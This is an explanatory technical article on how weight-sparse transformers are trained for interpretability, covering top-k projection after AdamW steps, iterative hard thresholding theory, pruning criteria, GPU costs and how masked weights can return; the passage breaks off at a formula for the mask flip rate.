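# How to train transformers in which almost all weights are zero

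## What a weight-sparse transformer is and what makes it hard to train

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Almost everything it has learned is stored in its weight matrices, large tables of numbers that training adjusts. In an ordinary or "dense" transformer, practically none of those numbers is exactly zero. A weight-sparse transformer is trained under a limit on how many of its weights can be nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

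### The motive and the price

People build these models because they want to understand how they work. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in a dense network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions at once. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled sparse network by packing many concepts into too few neurons. A tight limit on connections discourages this packing because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few places is poorly suited to representing a concept spread across hundreds.

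To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small next-token tasks in Python, such as choosing whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while still reaching a target loss, freezing every deleted part at its average activation. The remaining parts form the circuit for that task. They measure its size mainly in edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. At any given task loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The quote-closing circuit has 9 edges.

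An independent replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also mostly found smaller circuits, but it raised the concern that they may be unfaithful. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* provides evidence that does not depend on pruning a model down to a task. The researchers had a language model write a short account of when a given weight matters, then checked the account on held-out data. They judged 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights interpretable in two sparse transformers, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remained unexplained.

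Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of dense models of comparable capability. This qualifies the 16-fold figure, which compares models with equal loss, not equal compute. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding more total weights while holding the number of nonzero ones constant shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, so getting a good sparse model means training a very large one whose weights are mostly zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

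### The matrices and the constraint

Gao and colleagues use a model similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In most of their experiments, this vector has 2,048 entries, called channels. The embedding matrix supplies the starting vector. Each of eight layers then reads from the stream and adds to it, first through attention, which moves information between tokens, and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

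The table gives the size of each matrix, calculated for this reference from the published width, depth and vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. The counts leave out biases and assume the usual GPT-2 convention that the MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels.

| Matrix | What it does | Entries | Nonzero at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Maps a token to its starting vector | 4.2 million | 4,194 |
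| Query, key (each, per layer) | Determine which earlier tokens a token attends to | 4.2 million | 4,194 |
| Value (per layer) | Selects what to copy from those tokens | 4.2 million | 4,194 |
| Attention output (per layer) | Writes the copied content into the stream | 4.2 million | 4,194 |
| First MLP matrix (per layer) | Feeds the stream into the neurons | 16.8 million | 16,777 |
| Second MLP matrix (per layer) | Writes the neurons' results into the stream | 16.8 million | 16,777 |
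| Unembedding | Maps the final vector to next-token scores | 4.2 million | 4,194 |

Over eight layers, this comes to about 411 million weights, of which 411,000 would be nonzero. An average MLP neuron would keep about two incoming and two outgoing connections. At this width, the "few dozen" connections per neuron that OpenAI describes correspond to a density closer to 1 in 100.

Four terms recur from here on. The **L0** of a matrix or a model is its number of nonzero weights:

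$$\|\theta\|_0=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\theta_j\neq 0],$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all $N$ weights and the indicator equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. **Density** is L0 divided by $N$, and sparsity is one minus density. A **mask** is a pattern $z$ of ones and zeros that marks which weights are active, so that the model computes with $\theta = z\odot w$, each stored value $w_j$ multiplied by its own $z_j$. Sparsity is **unstructured** when the ones in the mask may fall anywhere in a matrix, with no requirement that they form rows, columns or blocks.

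The training problem is then to find

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\theta\|_0\le k .$$

The expression on the left is the ordinary next-token loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Only the budget $k$ is new. Gao and colleagues apply it to biases and token embeddings as well as to the matrices inside the layers. They deliberately leave one table dense. It adds a fixed score for each possible next token given the latest one, so the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table holds 4.2 million numbers, about ten times the sparse budget calculated above. Its size does little to make the model harder to understand, because the table's meaning is simple.

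### Why gradient descent cannot choose the weights

Under this constraint, training has to determine both which positions hold nonzero weights and what values those weights take. Once the mask, the set of positions allowed to be nonzero, is fixed, gradient descent handles the values in the usual way. Choosing the positions is harder because a single 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with 4,194 nonzero entries allows roughly $10^{14{,}400}$ different masks (a calculation), and the best mask for one matrix depends on the masks in all the others.

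L0, the number of nonzero weights, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Changing a weight from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count unchanged, so the derivative is zero wherever the weight is nonzero. At zero the count jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) say in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* that direct optimisation is intractable because L0 is not differentiable and $N$ weights have $2^N$ possible on-off patterns.

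A familiar substitute for L0 is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Unlike L0, it has a nonzero slope, and it can push weights to exactly zero. But it pulls large, useful weights towards zero along with the useless ones. L0 penalizes a weight of 0.01 as much as a weight of 10, which suits a model with very few connections better because each remaining connection may have to be strong.

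The gradient of the prediction loss is also a poor guide to which absent connections are worth adding. Suppose two weights in series contribute $a\,b\,x$ to the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is proportional to $a$. If both weights are zero, both derivatives are zero, even if adding both connections would reduce the loss considerably. This rarely happens in a dense network, but when only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, it happens on nearly every possible path.

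### Other things that go by the name of sparsity

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. Most of the weights are unused for any one token, but nearly all of them are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues call these models "weight-dense". Attention-sparse training, which Barez and colleagues treat separately in their survey, restricts which tokens attend to which but leaves the weight matrices dense.

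Sparse weights are most easily confused with sparse activations. An activation is a value the network computes anew for each input, while a weight stays the same for all inputs once training ends. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers explains that activation sparsity makes each feature switch on only occasionally, whereas weight sparsity permanently removes most of the connections between features. A model can have either without the other. Gao and colleagues use both. They keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network, because they found that moderate activation sparsity helps when added to weight sparsity, but too much hurts.

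Unstructured weight sparsity, in which the zeros are scattered through the matrices, is the hardest kind for hardware to exploit. Louizos and colleagues switched off whole neurons in their experiments, which lets a computer work with smaller matrices. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues put an Nvidia H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on those circuits and about 60 trillion on everything else. A program that skips scattered zeros generally has to use the slower circuits, and they found that it was faster only when fewer than about 1 percent of the weights were nonzero. Their training code was also not suited to such programs. So although 999 weights in 1,000 may be zero by the end, training takes as much computation as it would for a full model of the same size, which accounts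 for a good part of the 100-to-1,000-fold increase in compute.

### The AdamW update

Gao and colleagues train with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, and nearly every technique for sparse training changes something in or around its update. At step $t$ the optimizer computes, separately for each weight,

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t&=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_{t-1})\\
m_t&=m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\left(g_t-m_{t-1}\right)\\
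v_t&=v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\left(g_t^2-v_{t-1}\right)\\
\hat m_t&=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}\\
\theta_t&=\theta_{t-1}-\gamma\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}-\gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the current batch of text. The first moment $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out noise between batches. The second moment $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, which tracks how large the gradients for this weight tend to be. The division in the fourth line corrects for both averages starting at zero. The last line moves the weight by the learning rate $\gamma$ times the ratio of the two, so a weight with consistently tiny gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients.

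This equalising holds only while $\epsilon$ is small compared with $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger, the step is close to $\gamma\hat m_t/\epsilon$, and weights with small gradients barely move. This is seldom an issue in dense training. The default in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* is $10^{-8}$, and *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) omits $\epsilon$ from its analysis as insignificant. Gao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, ten million times the default.

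The term $\gamma\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW to keep this term separate from the gradient. If the decay is added to the loss instead, the optimizer divides it by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. This matters more than usual when a weight's size decides whether it stays in the model. The formula above follows PyTorch, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate, whereas Loshchilov and Hutter do not multiply it by the base learning rate. Setting $\lambda=0.1$ would remove a tenth of each weight per step under their convention, but only one part in 10,000 under PyTorch's with a learning rate of 0.001.

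This update doesn't produce exact zeros, so they have to come from an extra rule. Under the PyTorch settings just mentioned, a weight that received no gradient would still have 37 percent of its original value after 10,000 steps (by calculation).

### Three families of method

Magnitude masking with an annealed budget, used by Gao and colleagues, starts from a dense model. After every optimizer step, it sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. Prune-and-regrow keeps the number of nonzero weights constant from the start and periodically replaces some connections with an equal number of new ones. Learned L0 gates, which Louizos and colleagues introduced, attach a random on-off gate to each weight or group of weights and train the probability that the gate is open, which gradient descent can adjust because it varies continuously.

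Developers face the same decisions with every family of methods. They have to choose whether to rank weights by size, gradient or a learned score, and how often the ranking may change the mask. The budget of nonzero weights can be equal for every matrix or shared across matrices according to the ranking. It can start at its final level or fall towards it, quickly or slowly. A masked weight may keep its stored value, its gradient and its two optimizer moments, or lose any of them, and this determines whether it can return. The initial weights and learning rate need to suit a network in which each neuron sums a handful of inputs instead of thousands. A neuron can also lose all its connections unless a rule prevents it.

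These decisions interact, and the published experiments do not fully separate their effects. Gao and colleagues ran many of their experiments at different times with slightly different settings, and they caution that numbers from different plots are difficult to compare. Combining the best value from each plot therefore may not work.

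## Keeping only the largest weights after every optimizer step

Gao and colleagues produce exact zeros by applying a top-$k$ projection after every AdamW update. In each matrix, they keep the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Each forward pass therefore uses a model that meets the current limit on nonzero weights.

```
for each training step t:
    loss = next-token loss on a batch of text        # forward pass
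    g    = gradient of the loss for every weight,    # backward pass
           including the weights that are now zero
    g    = g / max(1, rms(g))                        # gradient clipping
    AdamW uses g to update m, v and every weight

    for each weight matrix or bias vector W:
        k   = density(t) × number of entries in W
        tau = k-th largest value of |W|
        set every entry of W with magnitude below tau to 0
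```

The clipping line shrinks the gradient whenever the root-mean-square of its entries, a measure of their typical size, exceeds 1. The density is the same for every matrix and falls during training. Gao and colleagues also keep an entry if zeroing it would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights, an exception the pseudocode leaves out.

The projection applies to the attention and MLP matrices, the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the biases. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a bias vector with 2,048 entries would keep two of them. AdamW runs unmodified. It uses gradients and keeps moments for every entry, including the zeros, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again.

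### One step by hand

Take a matrix with six entries and a budget of $k=3$, together with the gradient from one batch (all numbers invented for illustration):

$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0&-0.08\\0&-0.30&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
g=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&-0.40&-0.10\\0.025&0.10&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The root-mean-square of $g$ is about 0.18, so clipping changes nothing. Let weight decay and $\epsilon$ both be 0.1, as in Gao and colleagues' runs, and let the learning rate be 0.1, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes visible. If this is the first step, the corrected moments are simply $\hat m=g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}=|g|$, and AdamW turns each weight $w$ into $0.99\,w-0.1\,g/(|g|+0.1)$. The top middle entry, for example, goes from 0 to $0.1\times 0.40/0.50=0.08$. The whole matrix becomes

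$$
W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.445&0.080&-0.029\\-0.020&-0.347&0\end{pmatrix}
\quad\longrightarrow\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0.445&0.080&0\\0&-0.347&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The third-largest magnitude in $W'$ is 0.080, so the projection zeroes everything smaller. The top right weight, which was −0.08 before the step, is now zero, and the top middle weight, which was zero, is now nonzero. The bottom left weight also moved away from zero, but not far enough, so the projection set it back to zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the top middle weight would have reached only 0.008, and the projection would have kept the top right weight instead.

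### Projection and iterative hard thresholding

"Projection" has an exact meaning here. Among all matrices with at most $k$ nonzero entries, the operation finds the one closest to $W'$:

$$
T_k(W')=\arg\min_{\|Z\|_0\le k}\ \sum_{i,j}\left(Z_{ij}-W'_{ij}\right)^2 .
$$

Copying an entry into $Z$ adds nothing to this sum, while zeroing it adds its square, so zeroing the entries with the smallest magnitudes minimizes the sum. In the example, the sum is then about 0.0013, whereas keeping the three old positions would have made it 0.0068.

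Alternating gradient steps with this projection is a much older method called iterative hard thresholding. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, analysed it for reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries, which is possible if most of the entries are zero. Jain, Tewari and Kar (2014), in *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation*, studied it for a general loss $f$ and step size $\eta$:

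$$
\theta_{t+1}=T_k\!\left(\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\right).
$$

Gao and colleagues' procedure has this form, but uses an AdamW update instead of a plain gradient step. It also starts from a dense model and lowers $k$ during training, whereas the classical algorithm starts from all zeros and holds $k$ fixed. This form makes the method easy to add to existing training code. Lee, Park and colleagues' *JaxPruner*, a software library for sparsity research, treats most pruning algorithms as special optimizers that restrict the weights to a sparse region. A user wraps an ordinary optimizer and applies the mask after its update.

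### What the theory guarantees

Blumensath and Davies prove strong guarantees for signal reconstruction when the measurement matrix nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. The part of the error bound that comes from the initial error halves at each iteration, so the bound falls toward a floor set by the measurement noise and by how far the signal is from truly sparse. If the signal is exactly sparse and there is no noise, the algorithm converges to the true signal.

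Jain and colleagues cover a wider class of losses. They require the curvature of the loss along sparse directions to stay between a positive minimum $\alpha$ and a maximum $L$. Iterative hard thresholding then gets as close as desired to the best loss possible with $k^*$ nonzero weights, provided that it may itself use

$$
k\ \ge\ 32\left(\frac{L}{\alpha}\right)^{2}k^{*}.
$$

The guarantee therefore compares the result only with much sparser matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with 4,194 nonzero entries, if the curvature varies by a factor of 10, the theorem guarantees only a loss as low as that of the best matrix with a single nonzero entry (calculated from the theorem). Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid. *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) reports that, without strong assumptions, the algorithm is guaranteed to match only the best solution under a tighter limit on nonzero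 entries, not the best at its own sparsity level.

A transformer doesn't meet the curvature condition, because even the earlier example of two weights in series violates it. The loss $f(a,b)=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ is zero at $a=b=1$, but its gradient is also zero at $a=b=0$, so an algorithm that starts there never moves, even if its budget allows both weights to be nonzero. Positive curvature along sparse directions would rule out such a point. It would also rule out two different sparse solutions with equally low loss. A transformer has many of these, because swapping two neurons in an MLP along with their connections changes the weights but not the output.

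Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021), in *AC/DC*, proved convergence in a setting closer to neural networks, with noisy gradients and a loss that need not be convex. In place of convexity, they assumed that whenever the loss is above its minimum, the largest entries of the gradient are correspondingly large. The two-weight example violates this condition too, because its gradient vanishes at zero but its loss doesn't. Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026), in *AC/DC on a Budget*, extended the proof to updates that use only part of the gradient, but they kept the same condition and also required the discarded part to be small where it matters.

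Without such conditions, the available results are about stationary points. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) develops a related algorithm for pruning language models and proves that any limit it reaches is a point that one further projected gradient step cannot improve. The pair of zero weights is such a point, so the guarantee doesn't exclude a useless model. All of these proofs also assume a fixed $k$ and gradient steps or subproblems unlike AdamW's update, so the case for top-k projection in transformers is experimental.

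### Why magnitude is an imperfect guide

The projection finds the nearest sparse matrix, but nearest in weights isn't nearest in loss. For a small weight $w_j$ with gradient $g_j$, setting it to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$
\Delta\mathcal{L}_j\approx -g_jw_j+\tfrac12H_{jj}w_j^2 ,
$$

where $H_{jj}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Late in training the gradients of the surviving weights tend to be small, which leaves the second term. Ranking by magnitude then agrees with ranking by damage only if $H_{jj}$ is similar for all the weights in the matrix.

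A weight's magnitude is often a poor guide to its importance. Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed scoring weights by second derivatives of the error in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), explicitly to get beyond the assumption that magnitude equals importance. The follow-up *Second order derivatives for network pruning* warned that pruning by magnitude often removes the wrong weights, because a small weight can be necessary for low error. This happens partly because a weight's effect depends on what it multiplies. A weight of 0.05 that multiplies an activation of 20 contributes 1.0 to its neuron, while a weight of 0.5 that multiplies an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05. Some features in large language models are far larger than the rest, so *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input.

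*Lookahead* (2020) shows that magnitude pruning minimises the distortion of a single layer considered alone, and proposes a score that also accounts for the neighbouring layers. In one comparison, the new score gave an error about 1 percent lower than magnitude pruning when 12 percent of the weights remained, and 13 percent lower when 1.3 percent remained. The gap didn't widen steadily between those two points, but the larger gap at high sparsity is a concern for using magnitude pruning in models that keep only one weight in 1,000.

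Weights can also change in magnitude without changing what the model computes. In an ordinary attention head, multiplying all the weights that produce a value channel by 10 and dividing all the weights that take it as input by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged. But the first set of weights now ranks higher in its matrix, and the second set ranks lower in its own. Weight decay limits this effect because, among these rescalings, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the two sets have equal norms.

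Nittala and colleagues examined which weights are missed when selecting by magnitude. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with 90 percent of its weights at zero, alternating between phases that trained only the surviving weights and phases that trained all of them. When the masked weights were restored, many were close to zero but had large gradients. Many of the active weights had ended the sparse phase with small magnitudes and small gradients. Ranking by magnitude alone would favour weights of little use over ones whose large gradients were driving them to grow.

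Top-k projection after every step is less prone to this than a single round of pruning. After a step, a weight that was zero has a magnitude equal to that of its AdamW update. The projection therefore ranks weights that were already nonzero by their size, and weights that were zero by something close to a smoothed gradient. The weights that were zero are still at a disadvantage, because one update is small compared with a weight built up over thousands of steps. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't explore different masks as efficiently as it could.

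Despite all this, simple magnitude is hard to beat. *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) cites evidence that it works surprisingly well once each layer has a suitable density. In the JaxPruner experiments, Lee, Park and colleagues trained T5-Base, a transformer with 220 million parameters, while removing 80 percent of its weights. The dense model reached a loss of 2.57 per token. Gradual pruning by magnitude gave 2.98, compared with 3.28 for removing weights at random and 3.52 for a saliency score, which is meant to reflect each weight's effect on the loss. A criterion with a better theoretical basis can therefore do worse than random removal. Peste and colleagues note that second-order criteria do perform better than magnitude but need more computation and are harder to implement. This matters when some 400 million weights have to be ranked at every step, and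 magnitude needs no extra data or stored statistics.

An intermediate option that takes little extra computation is to weight each squared difference by AdamW's second moment, which the optimizer already stores and which roughly approximates the second derivative. The projection then keeps the entries with the largest $\hat v_jw_j^2$. Lee, Jang and colleagues use this weighting because they consider plain distance "far too removed" from the loss. Their complete method pruned the language model LLaMA-2-7B to 90 percent sparsity with 7.8 times lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the best earlier method. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, and it involves pruning an already trained model to 100 times the density of the sparsest transformers here. It is not known whether the weighting would help Gao and colleagues' procedure. Masked weights would also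 need special handling, because their gradients, and therefore their second moments, may be tiny.

### Finding the threshold quickly

Gao and colleagues found that top-k operations took a significant share of training time, both for the weights and for the activations. PyTorch's standard routine uses a radix sort, which repeatedly rearranges the numbers in memory. But the projection doesn't need the entries in order. It only needs a threshold that exactly $k$ of them exceed, and a binary search can find one by counting:

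```
low, high = 0, largest value of |W|
repeat:
    tau = (low + high) / 2
    c   = number of entries with |entry| > tau
    if c = k: stop
    if c > k: low = tau        # too many survive, so raise the threshold
    else:     high = tau       # too few survive, so lower it
set every entry with |entry| <= tau to 0
```

In the six-entry example, the search tries 0.2225 and then 0.111, and two entries exceed each of these thresholds. It then tries 0.056, which three entries exceed, and stops. A practical version needs a cap on the number of rounds, in case two entries tie at the threshold. Each round reads the matrix but writes almost nothing. Gao and colleagues report large speedups, which were clearest for activations because a graphics processor can search many short rows at once.

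An approximate top-k can be faster still. One method divides the entries into buckets and picks the largest few from each bucket in parallel, so it sometimes misses a large entry when a bucket contains many of them. Gao and colleagues tried such a method early on and found that it made training worse because the buckets lined up with the rows of the matrix. Suppose that each row of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix forms one bucket and that the whole matrix may keep 4,194 entries. Each row then keeps about two entries (4,194 / 2,048), whether it contains twenty strong weights or none. The limit was meant to apply only to the matrix as a whole, but the approximation also applies it to each row, which restricts how many connections a neuron or channel can have. Buckets that cut across rows and columns should avoid this problem.

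Gao and colleagues still consider approximate top-k promising, since training doesn't seem very sensitive to small selection errors as long as the last few steps are exact. They don't explain why the end is different, but a likely reason is that each projection replaces the previous selection, so a useful weight dropped mid-training can soon return and a spare one can soon be removed. No projection follows the final step to correct its mistakes. Making the few steps before it exact also lets the surviving weights adjust to their final mask.

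### Why the zeros save so little computation

A graphics processor multiplies large matrices in tiles. It copies a rectangular block from main memory to a small, fast memory on the chip, and its Tensor Cores multiply the whole block, in pieces of up to 128 by 256 numbers on recent Nvidia hardware. Skipping a tile saves time only if every entry in it is zero. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a tile of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, and if they fall at random, the chance of finding none works out to less than one in 100 trillion. The hardware therefore loads and multiplies practically every tile, and 99.9 percent of the multiplications are by zero.

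The alternative is to fetch the nonzero weights individually and multiply them on the processor's slower general-purpose cores. This should be faster below a density of about 6 percent, according to a calculation from the speeds of the two kinds of core alone. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1 percent, presumably because collecting numbers from scattered addresses takes extra time.

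More regular patterns of zeros suit the hardware better. Nvidia's chips have a fast mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four entries, and a matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 satisfies this almost everywhere. But the mode can at most double the speed, even with many more zeros, and Gao and colleagues generally got less. Removing weights in whole blocks would allow larger speedups but reduce quality. Lee, Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of an image transformer's weights and found that it reached 73.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, when they removed weights individually, compared with 67.6 percent when they removed them in 4 by 4 blocks. Blocks would also work against the purpose of these models, because they would force unrelated connections to be kept or removed together.

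Gao and colleagues argue that custom chips wouldn't close the gap. To use scattered weights, a chip needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up area that a dense design can use for more arithmetic units. Storage is easier to reduce. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, one of the released models, holds about 0.4 billion numbers at 32 bits each, or 1.6 gigabytes with the zeros written out. At a density of 1 in 1,000, the nonzero values and their positions would fit in about 3 megabytes (both sizes are calculated).

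Even an ideal program for sparse matrices would leave one part of training dense. Let $X$ be the activations that enter a layer, $W$ its weights, and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A training step needs three matrix products:

| Purpose | Product | Does it involve the sparse matrix $W$? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the layer's output | $XW$ | Yes |
| Pass the gradient back to earlier layers | $GW^\top$ | Yes |
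| Compute the gradient of the weights | $X^\top G$ | No |

The gradient of the weights depends only on activations and output gradients, so zeros in $W$ don't reduce the work of computing it. In a dense model the three products take equal amounts of arithmetic, so even if the two involving $W$ took none, a step would still need a third of the original work (a calculation). The projection keeps only $k$ entries of the updated matrix, but it selects them after the update, so the gradients that could be skipped aren't known in advance. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating the selection or spreading its computation over many steps, as prune-and-regrow methods do by changing the mask only occasionally. A method that did this would no longer give every weight a chance to become nonzero at every step.

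## Whether a zeroed weight can come back

Under Gao and colleagues' projection, every zeroed weight can return at any step. Its chance of returning depends on what the training program keeps for it while it is masked. The program can keep its stored value, its gradient and its two AdamW moments, which summarise past gradients. Published methods combine these in four ways. In the table, the threshold $\tau$ is the magnitude of the $k$-th largest entry in the matrix.

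| Design | Stored value | Gradient | AdamW moments | When a masked weight returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent removal | Discarded | Discarded | No longer needed | Never |
| Reset to zero | Set to zero after every step | Kept | Kept | When a single update exceeds $\tau$ |
| Hidden dense copy | Kept | Kept | Kept | When the stored value exceeds $\tau$ |
| Limited exploration set | Kept | Only for the largest masked weights | Only for the same weights | When the stored value exceeds $\tau$, but most stored values are frozen |

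Permanent removal is the simplest design, but zeroing a removed weight's gradient is not enough to keep it at zero. At each step, *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) applies the mask to the weights before the forward pass, to the gradients, and to the weights again after the optimizer step. The final masking is needed because the optimizer's first moment averages past gradients, so it keeps moving the weight after the gradient is zero. Gao and colleagues set the two averaging constants to $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. With those values, once its gradient stopped, a weight that had been moving steadily would drift about as far as it used to move in 12 steps (ignoring $\epsilon$). The drawback of permanent removal is that a mistake in the mask lasts for the rest of the run.

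### Starting again from zero

Gao and colleagues reset masked weights to zero, so each one starts every step at $\theta_{t-1}=0$. Weight decay has nothing to shrink, and the weight returns if

$$
\gamma\,\frac{|\hat m_t|}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}>\tau .
$$

If the gradient is constant, $|\hat m_t|=\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ and the fraction is just below 1. With these averaging constants, it can't exceed about 1.2 for any sequence of gradients once training is well under way (by calculation). Masked weights therefore can't come back in a matrix whose threshold is more than about 1.2 times the learning rate, however large their gradients, except where the rule of four nonzero weights per neuron brings one back. The mask should also settle as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, unless the thresholds fall with it.

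The first moment averages roughly the last ten gradients, so a masked weight whose gradient keeps the same sign takes a larger step than one whose gradient keeps changing sign. But the steps don't add up, because the projection resets the weight to zero after any step too small to bring it back.

### Keeping a hidden dense copy

In the third design, the program stores a full matrix $w$ and computes with a masked version of it, $\theta=z(w)\odot w$, where $z(w)$ marks the $k$ largest entries. The optimizer updates $w$. If it treated the mask as a constant, the chain rule would give $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w=z\odot\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta$, and masked weights would get no gradient at all. A straight-through estimator leaves out the $z$:

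$$
\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}\approx\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}.
$$

The forward pass still uses the hard mask, but every entry of $w$ now receives a gradient. This gradient is an approximation, because the program computes it at the sparse weights and applies it to the dense ones. Gao and colleagues' design doesn't need this approximation, since their masked weights are already zero when the program computes the gradient.

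Small updates can now accumulate. Suppose a hidden weight starts at zero and the ratio $r=\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ stays constant. After $n$ steps with weight decay $\lambda$,

$$
|w_n|=\frac{|r|}{\lambda}\left(1-(1-\gamma\lambda)^n\right),
$$

which approaches $|r|/\lambda$. The weight eventually returns if $|r|>\lambda\tau$, whereas the reset design requires $|r|>\tau/\gamma$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the second requirement is 10,000 times stricter.

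The next table applies both conditions to two masked weights, using those settings and Gao and colleagues' $\epsilon$ of 0.1. One has a constant gradient of 10, so $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 100 times $\epsilon$. The other has a constant gradient of 0.001, so $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is a hundredth of $\epsilon$. The numbers are calculated for illustration.

| | Gradient 10 | Gradient 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Change per step | 0.00099 | 0.0000099 |
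| Threshold 0.0005, reset to zero | Returns after 1 step | Never returns |
| Threshold 0.0005, hidden copy | Returns after 1 step | Returns after 51 steps |
| Threshold 0.01, reset to zero | Never returns | Never returns |
| Threshold 0.01, hidden copy | Returns after 11 steps | Returns after 1,065 steps |

With PyTorch's default $\epsilon$, both weights would move by 0.001 per step and return equally fast, even though one gradient is 10,000 times as large as the other.

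The drawback of accumulation is that noise accumulates too. If the first weight's gradient had the same size but a random sign at each step, its hidden value would wander by about $0.001\sqrt n$ and typically reach the higher threshold after about 100 steps. In the reset design, the same noise would produce steps of about 0.00023, and the projection would erase them. Moving a masked weight's hidden value also doesn't change its gradient, because the weight contributes nothing to the output. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as a weight approaches a good value. When a masked weight crosses the threshold, its contribution jumps from zero to full size.

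Stored magnitudes can still help rank the weights. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) reports results for a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters that keeps six of every eight weights active and rounds them to −1, 0 or 1 in the forward pass. Perplexity was 26.31 when the mask was chosen from the hidden full-precision weights and 32.23 when it was chosen from the rounded weights, many of which tie in magnitude. Resetting masked weights to zero also creates ties, but these do less harm because the active weights keep their exact values and the next update separates the masked ones.

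When two weights in series are both zero in the forward pass, neither gets a gradient along the path through them, even with dense gradients. With a hidden copy, the estimator still passes back a gradient of zero along that path, even if the copy holds large values for both weights.

### Measuring how often the mask changes

Most of the evidence on hidden copies comes from attempts to speed up training with Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four weights are zero. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, track the stability of such runs with the **flip rate**, the fraction of mask entries that change in one optimizer step:

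$$
r_t=\frac{\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|_1}{N}.
$$

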